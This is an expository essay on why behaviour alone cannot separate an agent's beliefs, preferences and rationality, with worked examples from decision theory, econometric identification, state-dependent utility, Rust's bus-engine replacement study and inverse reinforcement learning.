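# Why behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs, desires and rationality

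## What it means for behaviour to leave beliefs, desires and rationality undetermined

People explain one another's actions by what a person believes, what they want, and how well they turn the two into a decision. Several disciplines have turned this into a method. Economists use revealed preference analysis to infer preferences from purchases and career choices. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a goal from demonstrations of a task, so that a machine can pursue the goal in situations where nobody has demonstrated what to do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an application in which researchers fitted a model to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic and distance against safety and scenery.

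Different combinations of belief, desire and reasoning can produce the same behaviour. In economics, Manski (2004) pointed out in *Measuring Expectations* that the same choices may fit many pairings of preferences and expectations, so anyone who infers preferences from choices must first assume something about expectations. If the person may also reason badly in ways the observer doesn't know, their reasoning is a third unknown.

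### One umbrella and three explanations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility through the decision whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Adding numbers to that decision is enough to show the problem. Suppose a commuter can carry her umbrella or leave it at home, and her choice doesn't affect whether it rains. Her **belief** is the probability $q$ that she gives to rain. Her **utility** is a number for how much she wants each outcome. She assigns $-2$ to carrying the umbrella, $-c$ to getting wet, and $0$ to a dry walk with free hands. Carrying the umbrella gives her a utility of $-2$ for certain, while leaving it behind gives her $-qc$ on average. If she maximises expected utility, she carries it when $qc$ exceeds 2.

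An observer sees a woman carrying an umbrella. Perhaps she puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and the badness of getting soaked at 10, which gives an expected badness of 3. Perhaps she puts the chance at 0.6 and the badness at 5, which also gives 3. Or perhaps she has never weighed anything up, and takes the umbrella with her keys every morning whatever the sky looks like.

Her **policy** is her complete rule of behaviour, which gives the probability of each action in every situation. All three explanations give the same policy but derive it in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), represent each derivation as a **planner**, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. (**Reward** is the usual word for utility that an agent collects step by step.) The planner contains all of the person's rationality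 and biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with a policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward. One planner for the commuter multiplies the disutility of a soaking by 0.3 and compares the result with 2; another multiplies it by 0.6. The habit is a planner that returns "carry" whatever the reward, so it is compatible with every attitude to getting wet. In this framework a mistaken belief about rain is part of the planner, along with her other faults, although economists usually list beliefs separately.

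Real commuters are less regular. Rawat and Rust set out the standard way of allowing for this: the person has passing reasons that the observer cannot see (an armful of shopping, say), so that a perfectly deliberate choice looks random from outside. In the most common version of the model the probability of carrying the umbrella is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(qc-2)/\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the size of the unseen influences. With $\sigma = 1$ and $qc = 3$ she carries it on about 73 per cent of mornings, and it makes no difference whether the 3 comes from 0.3 and 10 or from 0.6 and 5. It could even come from something other than 3. Set $\sigma$ to 2 and $qc$ to 4, and the answer is again 73 per cent. If one reads $\sigma$ as carelessness, a strong desire pursued carelessly looks just like a weaker desire pursued with care.

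### Likelihoods, equivalence and identification

The commuter's $q$, $c$ and $\sigma$ are **latent variables**, quantities that a model posits to explain the data but that nobody observes. To infer them, a statistician compares hypotheses. The **likelihood** of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that actually came in. The **prior** is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone takes the data into account, and the **posterior** is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

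$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis, $D$ is the data, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses under consideration. Two hypotheses are **observationally equivalent** if every possible observation of a stated kind has the same probability under both. Their likelihoods are then equal for any data of that kind, so their relative odds after seeing the data are the same as their prior odds.

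Whether a quantity is identified depends on the type of data available. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, bases his definitions on what one could know from unlimited data of the type one has. A quantity is **point identified** if no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. Otherwise, all the values equivalent to the true one form an identified set. The quantity is **partially identified** if this set has more than one value but excludes some that the model allows. If it excludes none, the data carry no information about the quantity, a case that *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) distinguishes from partial identification.

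Further observations can shrink the set of beliefs and desires that fit the commuter's behaviour. Assume that she does calculate, and without noise. If she carries the umbrella when the nuisance is 2, the observer can rule out every pair with $qc$ below 2, such as a 0.1 chance of rain and a cost of 10, but a large region remains. Suppose she is then given heavier and heavier umbrellas, and stops carrying them when the nuisance reaches 3. The product $qc$ is now point identified at 3, but $q$ and $c$ could still be 0.3 and 10, 0.6 and 5, or 0.5 and 6. The observer also learns that $c$ is at least 3, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the observer then asks her how likely she thinks rain is, and trusts the answer, dividing 3 by that probability gives $c$.

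Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes a research programme in which the investigator first finds the set of values consistent with the data alone, then adds assumptions and reports how far each one shrinks the set. Readers can then see how much of a conclusion came from the data. She also quotes a warning from Koopmans and Reiersøl, two founders of the subject, against choosing a model because it makes the interesting quantity identifiable. In the umbrella example, we could determine $c$ by assuming that everyone knows the true chance of rain, but the assumption's convenience is not evidence that it is true.

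### Scarce data and data of the wrong kind

An observer can be ignorant of the commuter's mind for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is a shortage of observations, which watching her for longer would fix. Suppose she carries the umbrella on 73 per cent of mornings, and the observer is trying to tell whether the rate is 73 or 50 per cent. If she carried it on six of ten mornings, the evidence would favour 50 per cent by about 1.2 to 1. If she carried it on 73 of 100 mornings, the evidence would favour 73 per cent by about 59,000 to 1.

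More data does not help with the other kind, **non-identifiability**. She might assign the outcome a probability of 0.3 and a disutility of 10, or a probability of 0.6 and a disutility of 5. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is exactly 1, however many mornings we observe.

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated the problem of identification from that of limited data by supposing that the investigator already has the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample provides, and asking what remains unknown. His example is a market in which price and quantity settle where a demand line crosses a supply line, while unobserved influences shift both lines. A prankster who knows the two true equations adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the sum as the demand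 equation. He mixes them in other proportions to get a false supply equation. His equations have the same form as the true ones, and every price and quantity that satisfies the true equations also satisfies his. As long as his demand line slopes down and his supply line slopes up, no number of observations can show that his equations are false.

A new variable would expose the prankster. Suppose rainfall during the growing season affects the supply of a crop but not the demand for it. Any mixture of the two equations that the prankster passes off as demand now contains rainfall, so the investigator can reject it and recover the true demand equation. The investigator still can't recover the supply equation. If rainfall turns out not to affect supply, the investigator can't recover the demand equation either.

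A forecast could do for the commuter what rainfall does in Koopmans's example, because it would change her belief about rain, provided she trusts it, without changing her dislike of getting wet. Testing her with heavier umbrellas wouldn't separate the two, because however many the observer tries, he can measure only the product of her belief and her dislike.

Ignorance from limited data and ignorance from lack of identification can each occur without the other. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* notes that a quantity can be point identified and still be hard to estimate from a realistic sample. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the opposite extreme, an observer who knows a person's policy and the environment perfectly. Watching any longer would teach this observer nothing, yet the observer still can't tell which combination of planner and reward produced the policy.

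### Decisions that follow one another

Most decisions have consequences for later ones. If the commuter leaves her umbrella at the office on a clear evening, she won't have it at home in the morning. The standard model for such cases is the **Markov decision process**, which Rawat and Rust define by five ingredients:

- a set of states $S$, each a full description of the situation (where the umbrella is, what the sky looks like);
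- a set of actions $A$ (carry it, leave it);
- transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$ if she takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

With $\beta = 0.9$, a cost of 2 that falls tomorrow weighs 1.8 today, and the same cost ten days off weighs about 0.7. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value from a starting state $s$ is the total discounted reward to expect from following it:

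$$V_\pi(s) = E\left[R_0 + \beta R_1 + \beta^2 R_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward she collects $t$ steps after starting in $s$, and $E$ is the average over everything that could happen while she follows $\pi$.

A rational agent picks the policy with the highest value. In each state, that means taking the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of what is likely to come next, which is the content of Bellman's equation:

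$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left[r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\right]$$

Her choice depends on what she believes the transition probabilities are. Economists often assume that these beliefs match the real probabilities, an assumption they call rational expectations.

Rawat and Rust write the policy as a function of the discount factor, rewards and beliefs, $\pi = f(\beta, r, p)$. The identification problem is whether $\beta$, $r$ and $p$ can be recovered from $\pi$. Without further restrictions they can't, because they contain more unknown numbers than the policy has known ones. For example, if the commuter goes home without her umbrella, she may expect a dry morning, not mind rain much, or care little this evening about what happens tomorrow, or she may simply have forgotten it.

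### Which questions the ambiguity touches

Predicting what the commuter will do on another ordinary morning is safe, because every surviving explanation gives the same answer. The explanations part company when something changes. In the noiseless version of the example, with the nuisance of carrying back at 2, they predict the following:

| Explanation | Ordinary morning | Nuisance of carrying rises to 4 | Raincoat halves the cost of getting wet | Forecast of 0.3, which she believes |
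|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance 0.3, cost 10 | carries | leaves it | leaves it | carries |
| Chance 0.6, cost 5 | carries | leaves it | leaves it | leaves it |
| Habit | carries | carries | carries | carries |

Even on an ordinary morning, her behaviour also leaves open what she wants and whether she is making a mistake. A soaking might be a loss of 10 to her, or 5, or, if she acts from habit, some amount that her behaviour does not reveal. Suppose that it really rains on three such mornings in ten. If a soaking is a loss of 10, she is right to carry the umbrella. If it is a loss of 5, she is putting up with a nuisance of 2 to avoid an average loss of 1.5, and a better forecast would help her. If she already has the chance right, a better forecast is useless to her and she would gain more from a lighter umbrella.

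Manski found a case of this in research on education, where economists had made various assumptions about how young people form expectations of what schooling will earn them. Suppose that students ignore their own ability when they form these expectations, but a researcher assumes that they take it into account. Manski showed that this error about the students' beliefs may lead the researcher to misjudge their desires as well, and to conclude from their choices that they don't care about the returns to schooling at all.

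Changed conditions matter most to people who make government policy. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world and has varied it little, so past purchases give little direct evidence of what buyers would do if the tax fell. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast is only as good as the preferences it uses, and Rawat and Rust also point out that two reward functions that imply the same behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can imply different behaviour under another. Beliefs raise the same difficulty. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show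 that two internal models of the world can agree on everything an observer has seen but lead to different actions after an intervention.

Behaviour can still settle some questions about changed conditions. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) gives the general test: data identify the answer to a question exactly when all the observationally equivalent explanations give the same answer. The raincoat question passes if the observer has ruled out habit by trying heavier umbrellas. The raincoat halves $qc$ from 3 to 1.5 whatever the separate values of $q$ and $c$, so the commuter leaves her umbrella at home. The forecast question fails because the equivalent explanations give different answers.

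## Betting choices and the separation of probability from utility

An observer who watches the commuter can infer only the product of her belief about rain and her dislike of getting soaked. Bets seem to avoid this problem because the observer chooses the prizes. Suppose the commuter can choose between a bet that pays $100 if it rains and one that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. Because the prizes are the same, her choice should show which event she thinks is more likely. Frank Ramsey, in the 1920s, and Leonard Savage, in a 1954 book, developed this idea into methods for measuring both probability and utility from a person's preferences between bets.

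### From preferences to numbers

Ramsey first looks for an event that a woman treats like a fair coin toss. For any two prizes, she doesn't mind whether she gets the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't, or the other way round. Ramsey gives that event a probability of 1/2 and uses it to measure her utilities. On a scale where nothing has a utility of 0 and a holiday has a utility of 1, a bicycle has a utility of 0.5 if she is indifferent between it and an even chance of the holiday or nothing. A watch has a utility of 0.25 if she is indifferent between it and an even chance of the bicycle or nothing. Ramsey can then use these utilities to measure her other probabilities. If she is indifferent between the watch and a ticket for the holiday that is valid only if it snows, her probability of snow must be 0.25.

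Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists rarely separate measuring how strongly someone believes and desires things from justifying claims about what rational belief and desire are like. This section is about the measuring.

Savage does without the coin. He considers preferences between **acts**, where an act $f$ assigns a prize $f(s)$ to every possible state of the world $s$, and he lists postulates that the preferences should satisfy. Two of them will matter below. His third postulate requires (among other things) that if a person prefers one prize to another, she also prefers it conditional on any event that makes a difference to her choices. His fourth requires that the event she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the stakes: if she would rather have $100 on rain than $100 on heads, she would also rather have $5 on rain than $5 on heads.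 Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, sets out the theorem that follows. If her preferences satisfy all the postulates, there are a probability $P$ and a utility $u$ such that she weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ exactly when

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

(Savage's own version has infinitely many states and uses an integral instead of the sum.) The utility is unique once we choose its zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. As the theorem is usually stated, the probability is unique without any such choice. If that were right, anyone who obeyed the postulates would reveal her exact degrees of belief by betting.

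### A prize worth the same in every state

In Savage's formula $u$ depends on the prize and not on the state in which she receives it. Suppose instead that the worth of a prize $x$ may vary with the state, and write it $U(s,x)$. A bet that pays $x_s$ in state $s$ then has the value $\sum_s P(s)\,U(s,x_s)$. Now take any other probability $Q$ that is positive wherever $P$ is, and multiply and divide by it:

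$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(s,x_s) \;=\; \sum_s Q(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,U(s,x_s)\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is itself a utility function. Someone with beliefs $Q$ and these adjusted utilities therefore values every bet exactly as someone with $P$ and $U$ does, and ranks all bets in the same order. Tsakas (2023) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that even a complete record of a person's preferences between bets can't show which of the two pairs is hers.

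This is consistent with the theorem because Savage's probability is unique only among accounts in which a prize is worth the same in every state. If utility depends on the prize alone under both accounts, $P(s)/Q(s)$ must be the same number in every state, and since both sets of probabilities add up to one, $Q$ must equal $P$. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state a convention, because no choice between bets could refute it. Savage's third and fourth postulates don't establish it either. They guarantee that some utility function of this kind fits the person's preferences, but they don't show that it is the one she has.

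The best-known example comes from Robert Aumann's letter to Savage of 8 January 1971. In Baccelli's telling, a Mr Smith has a gravely ill wife, who faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon, she would like his expert opinion of her chances, and she asks a decision theorist to extract it from his bets. Suppose he is just willing to give up $2 payable if she dies in return for $1 payable if she lives. Any of the following would explain it:

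| His probability that she lives | Worth of a dollar if she lives | Worth of a dollar if she dies | Expected worth of $1 paid if she lives | Expected worth of $2 paid if she dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/5 | 8 | 1 | 8/5 | 8/5 |

Under Savage's method, Mr Smith's bets imply that he gives his wife a 2/3 chance of surviving. But a man who thought she had an even chance, and who would enjoy money half as much without her, would make the same bets. So would a man who thought she would probably die, if he would enjoy money even less without her. Any of these combinations of belief and utility will do for predicting Mr Smith's next bet. But his wife is deciding whether to have the operation, so she needs to know what he actually believes about her chances.

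Baccelli imagines a husband who would become cautious as a widower, so that $x$ dollars would be worth $x$ to him if his wife lived but only $\sqrt{x}$ if she died. He thinks she has a 1/2 chance of living. He can stake a prize either on her death or on an event that has a one in ten chance and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100 he picks the unlikely event, since a tenth of 100 is more than half of 10. With a prize of $9 he picks her death, since half of 3 is more than a tenth of 9. This switch violates Savage's fourth postulate, so the observer knows that something is wrong. But a husband to whom money would mean nothing if she died violates no postulate. He stakes nothing on her death, so under Savage's method he counts as thinking her death impossible. Satisfying the postulates therefore does not show that the method has identified a person's beliefs.

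Savage replied that Aumann had misdescribed the prizes. Mr Smith is choosing between outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed", not between sums of money, and if the list of prizes distinguishes these outcomes, each prize can keep a fixed worth. Baccelli objects that Savage's theorem needs preferences over every assignment of prizes to states, so Mr Smith would have to rank acts that deliver "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed. The redescription also makes it impossible to express the thought that money is worth less to a widower. Savage doesn't seem to have thought the matter closed. Tsakas quotes him as calling the problem serious and adding, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

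Ramsey's method has the same gap. He required his coin-like event to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the person doesn't care whether it happens. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) objects that this requirement assumes the problem is already solved. The choices taken to show that an event has a probability of 1/2 are equally consistent with a probability of 1/3 if money is worth twice as much to the person when the event happens.

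### The same bets from a different decision rule

The people described so far all maximise expected utility. If the observer doesn't assume this, there is another way in which preferences fail to determine beliefs. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, observed that preferences which fit a person with probabilistic beliefs also fit a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

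A change of scale is enough to show it. Suppose a woman rates every event from 1, for the impossible, to 10, for the certain, so that an event with the probability $P$ gets the rating $b = 9P + 1$. She rates heads at 5.5 and tails at 5.5. Probabilities of exclusive alternatives add up, but her two ratings add up to 11 and she rates "heads or tails" at 10. Now give her the rule of choosing the bet with the largest value of

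$$\sum_s \left(b(s) - 1\right) u(x_s)$$

Since $b - 1$ is $9P$, this is nine times the expected utility, so she makes the same choices as someone who believes $P$ and maximises expected utility. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, her planner has changed to compensate for her beliefs.

Elliott, in *Realism and representations in decision theory*, asks whether such alternatives describe different psychologies or the same one in another notation. The second answer seems plausible for this example, because the ratings can be converted back to probabilities, as Fahrenheit can to Celsius, and they never change which of two events the agent thinks more likely. In Aumann's example that does change, since Mr Smith thinks his wife will probably live according to one row of the table but not according to another.

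A change of decision rule can also reflect a real difference in how someone decides, not just a change of notation. A fourth husband might give his wife an even chance of living and value money equally either way, but wishful thinking makes him give double weight to whatever happens if she lives when he decides. His bets match those in the table, but he is making a mistake by his own standards, unlike the man in the first row, who would get more out of money if his wife lived.

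Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek reject the idea that a degree of belief is simply a disposition to bet. They describe a Zen monk who is indifferent to everything that might happen. He is confident that a mountain stands across the valley, but no bet could reveal this because no prize attracts him. Eriksson and Hájek take degree of belief as a basic concept and treat choices as evidence about it. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue that defining a person's beliefs as whatever numbers a theorem like Savage's assigns to her is either inaccurate or uninteresting. They think similar problems undercut the attempt to use such theorems to show that a rational person's beliefs must obey the laws of probability.

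Both replies make it easier to admit evidence other than bets, most obviously what people say they believe. As Baccelli explains, economists have preferred bets partly because they want to know the beliefs a person is ready to act on, and a stated belief might not be one of those.

### Choices that restore uniqueness, and their price

One way to separate Mr Smith's beliefs from his utilities is to ask what he would prefer if he were given the probabilities. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, supplemented a person's actual preferences with those he would have under hypothetical probabilities of the states. In a related theorem by Karni and Schmeidler, Mr Smith would rank lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and she has lived", using stated chances instead of his own opinion of the operation. If he would give up $2 with her dead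 for $1 with her alive when both outcomes have a chance of 1/2, a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she lives. Since he bets at the same rate when relying on his own beliefs, his own probability that she will live must be 1/2.

Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, report that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer, while Karni and Schmeidler's system does guarantee one. But nobody can observe the preferences that Karni and Schmeidler's system needs. An experimenter can't give Mr Smith a lottery that decides whether his wife lives. And when two lotteries give her different chances of survival, he has to say which he would prefer while believing one thing in the first case and something else in the second, which is a choice that, as Baccelli says, no one ever makes.

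In 1961 Jacques Drèze proposed keeping to real choices and studying people who can influence the event they are betting on. His example was an archer. Suppose the archer is a bad loser, so that a dollar is worth 2 to him after a hit and 1 after a miss, and that hitting the target is worth a further 10 in pride. An observer offers him one sum for a hit and another for a miss, and watches whether he tries to hit. If a hit pays nothing, he starts missing on purpose once a miss pays more than $10. If a hit pays $5, he does so once a miss pays more than $20. An extra $5 on a hit therefore balances an extra $10 on a miss, so the observer can conclude that a dollar is worth twice as much to him after a hit. If the archer, when he is trying to hit, will give up at most $2 on a miss for $1 on a hit, the observer can infer that he gives himself an even chance of hitting, rather than the two chances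 in three that this trade would imply if a dollar were worth the same to him either way.

Karni builds a general theory on these balancing bets, which he calls constant utility bets because their payments offset the direct effect of the outcome. In one of his medical examples, a man can diet and exercise to reduce his risk of a heart attack, and an insurance policy is a bet on whether he has one. The theory needs preferences over whole plans, which specify an action and a bet for every test result the man might receive. It also assumes that how strongly he prefers one payment to another, given his state of health, doesn't depend on what he did or learned beforehand. The theory doesn't cover Mr Smith, because he has no influence on the operation.

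Drèze and Aldo Rustichini argued that beliefs and state-dependent utilities can be separated only where the person has such influence. Baccelli disputes this and argues that people who don't maximise expected utility are less exposed to the problem. For example, suppose a very cautious bettor thinks the probability of some event lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and judges each bet by the least favourable figure in that range. He uses 0.4 for a bet that would leave him better off if the event happens than if it doesn't, and 0.6 for one that would leave him worse off. The rate at which he trades dollars between the two cases therefore jumps at the bets that leave him equally well off either way, so an observer who finds the jump learns where his utilities are equal. But the observer must already know that the bettor follows this rule, which is an assumption about his planner.

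### Choices before and after information

New information might seem to offer an easy way out, since it changes beliefs and leaves tastes alone. But evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor in every account. Suppose a test comes out favourably, and that this is four times as likely if Mrs Smith is going to live. A husband who began at 1/2 moves to 4/5, and one who began at 2/3 moves to 8/9. If a dollar is worth twice as much to the first man when she lives, and the same either way to the second, both now bet at eight to one. They agreed before the news and they still agree. (The commuter's forecast in the umbrella example worked because she adopted the figure of 0.3 whatever she had believed before.)

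Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, showed how to get further by looking at how often people make each choice. His theorem says that choice frequencies under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other, identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities. A calculation with many husbands in Mr Smith's position gives the idea. Without a test, they all bet on survival at two to one. With a test, half get good news and bet at eight to one, and half get bad news and bet at one to two. The two accounts read these bets as follows:

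| Worth of a dollar if she lives, compared with if she dies | Belief without the test | Belief after good news | Belief after bad news | Average after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| The same | 2/3 | 8/9 | 1/3 | about 0.61 |

Someone who follows Bayes' rule expects the evidence to leave his belief unchanged on average. The first account meets this condition. The second doesn't, because husbands who began with a belief of 2/3 would have expected good news 60 per cent of the time, and they got it 50 per cent of the time. Lu also proves that one source of information is enough if the observer knows its signal structure, here how often the test gives good news for patients who live and for patients who die. If it does so for 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, good news half the time implies an initial belief of 1/2.

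The calculation assumes that the husbands' expectations about the test match the real frequency of good results. If they were overconfident about the results, the observer would misread their beliefs about their wives. The calculation also needs a lot of data, as Tsakas notes, so the method suits decisions that people make repeatedly. Lu applies it to bias in hiring, loan approvals and medical advice.

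Tsakas instead proposes betting on a different event. In his example, a woman's husband is paralysed but may recover, and she would value money more if he did. He is in a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo, and she doesn't know which he got. An experimenter offers her a bet on which it was, void unless he recovers, and then the same bet, void unless he stays paralysed. Within each bet, his health is the same whether she wins or loses, so the difference in how much she values money doesn't affect her choice.

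Suppose her odds are two to one that he got the drug if he recovers, and three to one that he got the placebo if he doesn't. She must then think that the drug doubles his chance of recovery and cuts his chance of staying paralysed to a third. Only one pair of figures satisfies both conditions, a 0.8 chance of recovery with the drug and 0.4 without it. The trial plays the same role as rainfall in Koopmans's market, and it too depends on an assumption from outside the data, that once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. A drug with lasting side effects would make that assumption false. She must also believe that the drug has some effect on recovery, since otherwise her odds would be even in both bets and would be consistent with any chance of recovery.

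Mackenzie (2025), in *Subjective inference*, studies what an observer can learn from a different kind of assessment, a ranking of events by how far a private clue supports them. He imagines a betting market that gives a 77 per cent chance that an archery champion's first arrow to strike the target will hit the bullseye. A gambler who shares that opinion privately learns something and starts buying bets that the arrow misses the bullseye. Perhaps a friend has told her that it missed, and her probability of a bullseye has dropped to zero. Or perhaps she has seen that the champion is drunk, and it has dropped to 25 per cent. At current prices, she would rank the available bets in the same order in both cases.

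Mackenzie proves that if the gambler's clue was one of the events she ranks, her ranking fixes her new beliefs but not her old ones. The champion's drunkenness is not one of those events. An observer who assumed it was would conclude that she now thinks a bullseye is impossible, and he could not detect the mistake from her ranking. Mackenzie's market example also assumes that the gambler is risk-neutral and values a dollar equally wherever the arrow lands. Aumann's example calls the second assumption into question.

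## Replacing bus engines, and inferring goals from sequences of decisions

An experimenter who offers bets chooses the prizes, but someone studying a sequence of linked decisions can often only observe them. The standard study of such decisions is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which examines when Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin, chose to replace bus engines. Rust picked this case because it was a simple, concrete test of a method for inferring a manager's costs from his decisions.

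### What Rust observed and what he assumed

In teaching materials on the study, the economist Iskhakov explains that each bus came into the shop once a month, and Zurcher either gave it ordinary maintenance or replaced its engine. A new engine cost a lump sum upfront, while an old one cost more to maintain as its mileage rose. Rust fitted his model to the records of 104 buses. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) reports that 45 of these buses had no engine replacement, 58 had one and a single bus had two, for a total of 60.

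The state of a bus is its mileage since the last new engine. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) describes a version of the model with 90 mileage bands, in which a bus that keeps its engine stays in its band, moves up one or moves up two each month, with fixed probabilities. Maintenance costs are proportional to mileage, and a new engine has a fixed cost. If only mileage and these costs affected his decisions, Zurcher would replace every engine on reaching some cutoff mileage. Shum points out in *Lecture notes* that such a model can't explain why he might replace one engine at 20,000 miles and keep another. Rust therefore added unseen influences, like those on the commuter.

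He also had to assume that Zurcher minimises expected discounted costs and expects mileage to build up at its actual rate. He assumed too that the buses are alike, and that the unseen influences follow a particular probability distribution and are independent from one month to the next. Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. For instance, *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (2024) refits the data using a model in which the manager may dislike risk and his preferences over different months don't simply add up.

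### One formula, reached from two directions

Economists call models like Rust's **dynamic discrete choice**. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the total a person expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards, leaving out the unseen influences on the present choice. Under Rust's assumptions, as Rawat and Rust show, the probability of each action is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

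where

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$$

This is the **softmax** formula. With two actions and no future to consider, it reduces to the formula for the commuter who carries her umbrella on 73 per cent of mornings. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ before the person learns the month's unseen influences.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, later arrived at the same formula. Brian Ziebart and colleagues looked for the most random policy that still matches the demonstrator's average behaviour on a list of features, such as the length and type of road a driver uses, and the policy they found is a softmax. In an early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, their method correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes held back from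 the fitting.

The two fields explain the randomness differently. In Rust's model, Zurcher always does what is best given reasons that only he can see. In the machine-learning version, the person gets a bonus for being unpredictable, and Rawat and Rust say it isn't clear why anyone would want that. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used a similar formula and treated departures from the best action as errors. If a manager replaces a sound engine one month in ten, we can't tell from the frequency alone whether he has a good reason, likes variety or judges engines badly. From here on, we treat the softmax as the agreed planner, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann drop.

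### Three managers who replace the same engines

A simplified version of Zurcher's garage shows how changes in cost, expected wear and patience can offset one another. An engine is either good or worn. Keeping a good engine costs nothing, keeping a worn one costs $c$ a month in extra upkeep, and a new engine costs $R$ and is in good condition the following month. The manager thinks that a good engine has a chance $w$ of being worn by next month if he keeps it, and that a worn engine stays worn. He replaces good engines in 10 per cent of months and worn ones in 50 per cent. With $\sigma$ set to 1, costs are measured in units set by the unseen influences.

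Replacement leads to the same place whatever the old engine was like: the manager pays $R$ and has a good engine next month. $Q$ for replacing is therefore the same in both states. By the softmax formula, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, so a good engine must be worth $\log 0.5 - \log 0.1 = \log 5$, or about 1.61, more to him than a worn one. He keeps a good engine nine times as often as he replaces it, so $R - \beta w \log 5 = \log 9$. He keeps and replaces worn engines equally often, so $c = R - \beta \log 5$. Those are two equations in four unknowns, and all three of the following managers satisfy them:

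| Manager | Discount factor $\beta$ | Expected chance of wear $w$ | Cost of a new engine $R$ | Upkeep of a worn engine $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, expects slow wear | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.49 | 1.04 |
| Patient, expects fast wear | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.07 | 1.62 |
| Short-sighted | 0 | any | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The short-sighted manager ignores next month's savings, so he replaces half his worn engines only if a month's upkeep costs as much as a new engine. A patient manager does the same when upkeep is much lower, because a new engine saves him money later. If he also expects new engines to wear out quickly, both costs have to be higher to produce the same behaviour.

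Rust tested whether Zurcher was patient. He compared a model with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 to a short-sighted one with a factor of 0, and rejected the short-sighted one, though the evidence was not overwhelming (p = 0.053). Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, cleared up some discrepancies in the data and reached nearly the same p-values. But the test relies on Rust's assumption that upkeep costs follow a simple formula in mileage. If upkeep costs could take any value in each mileage band, the short-sighted model would fit every possible set of replacement probabilities exactly, so no amount of data on bus replacements could rule it out.

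### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust count the unknowns for the general case. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the discount factor, rewards and transition probabilities come to

$$1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|$$

numbers, and the policy supplies only $|S|(|A|-1)$. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is 211 unknowns against 10 observable choice probabilities. With 90 mileage bands it is 16,291 against 90.

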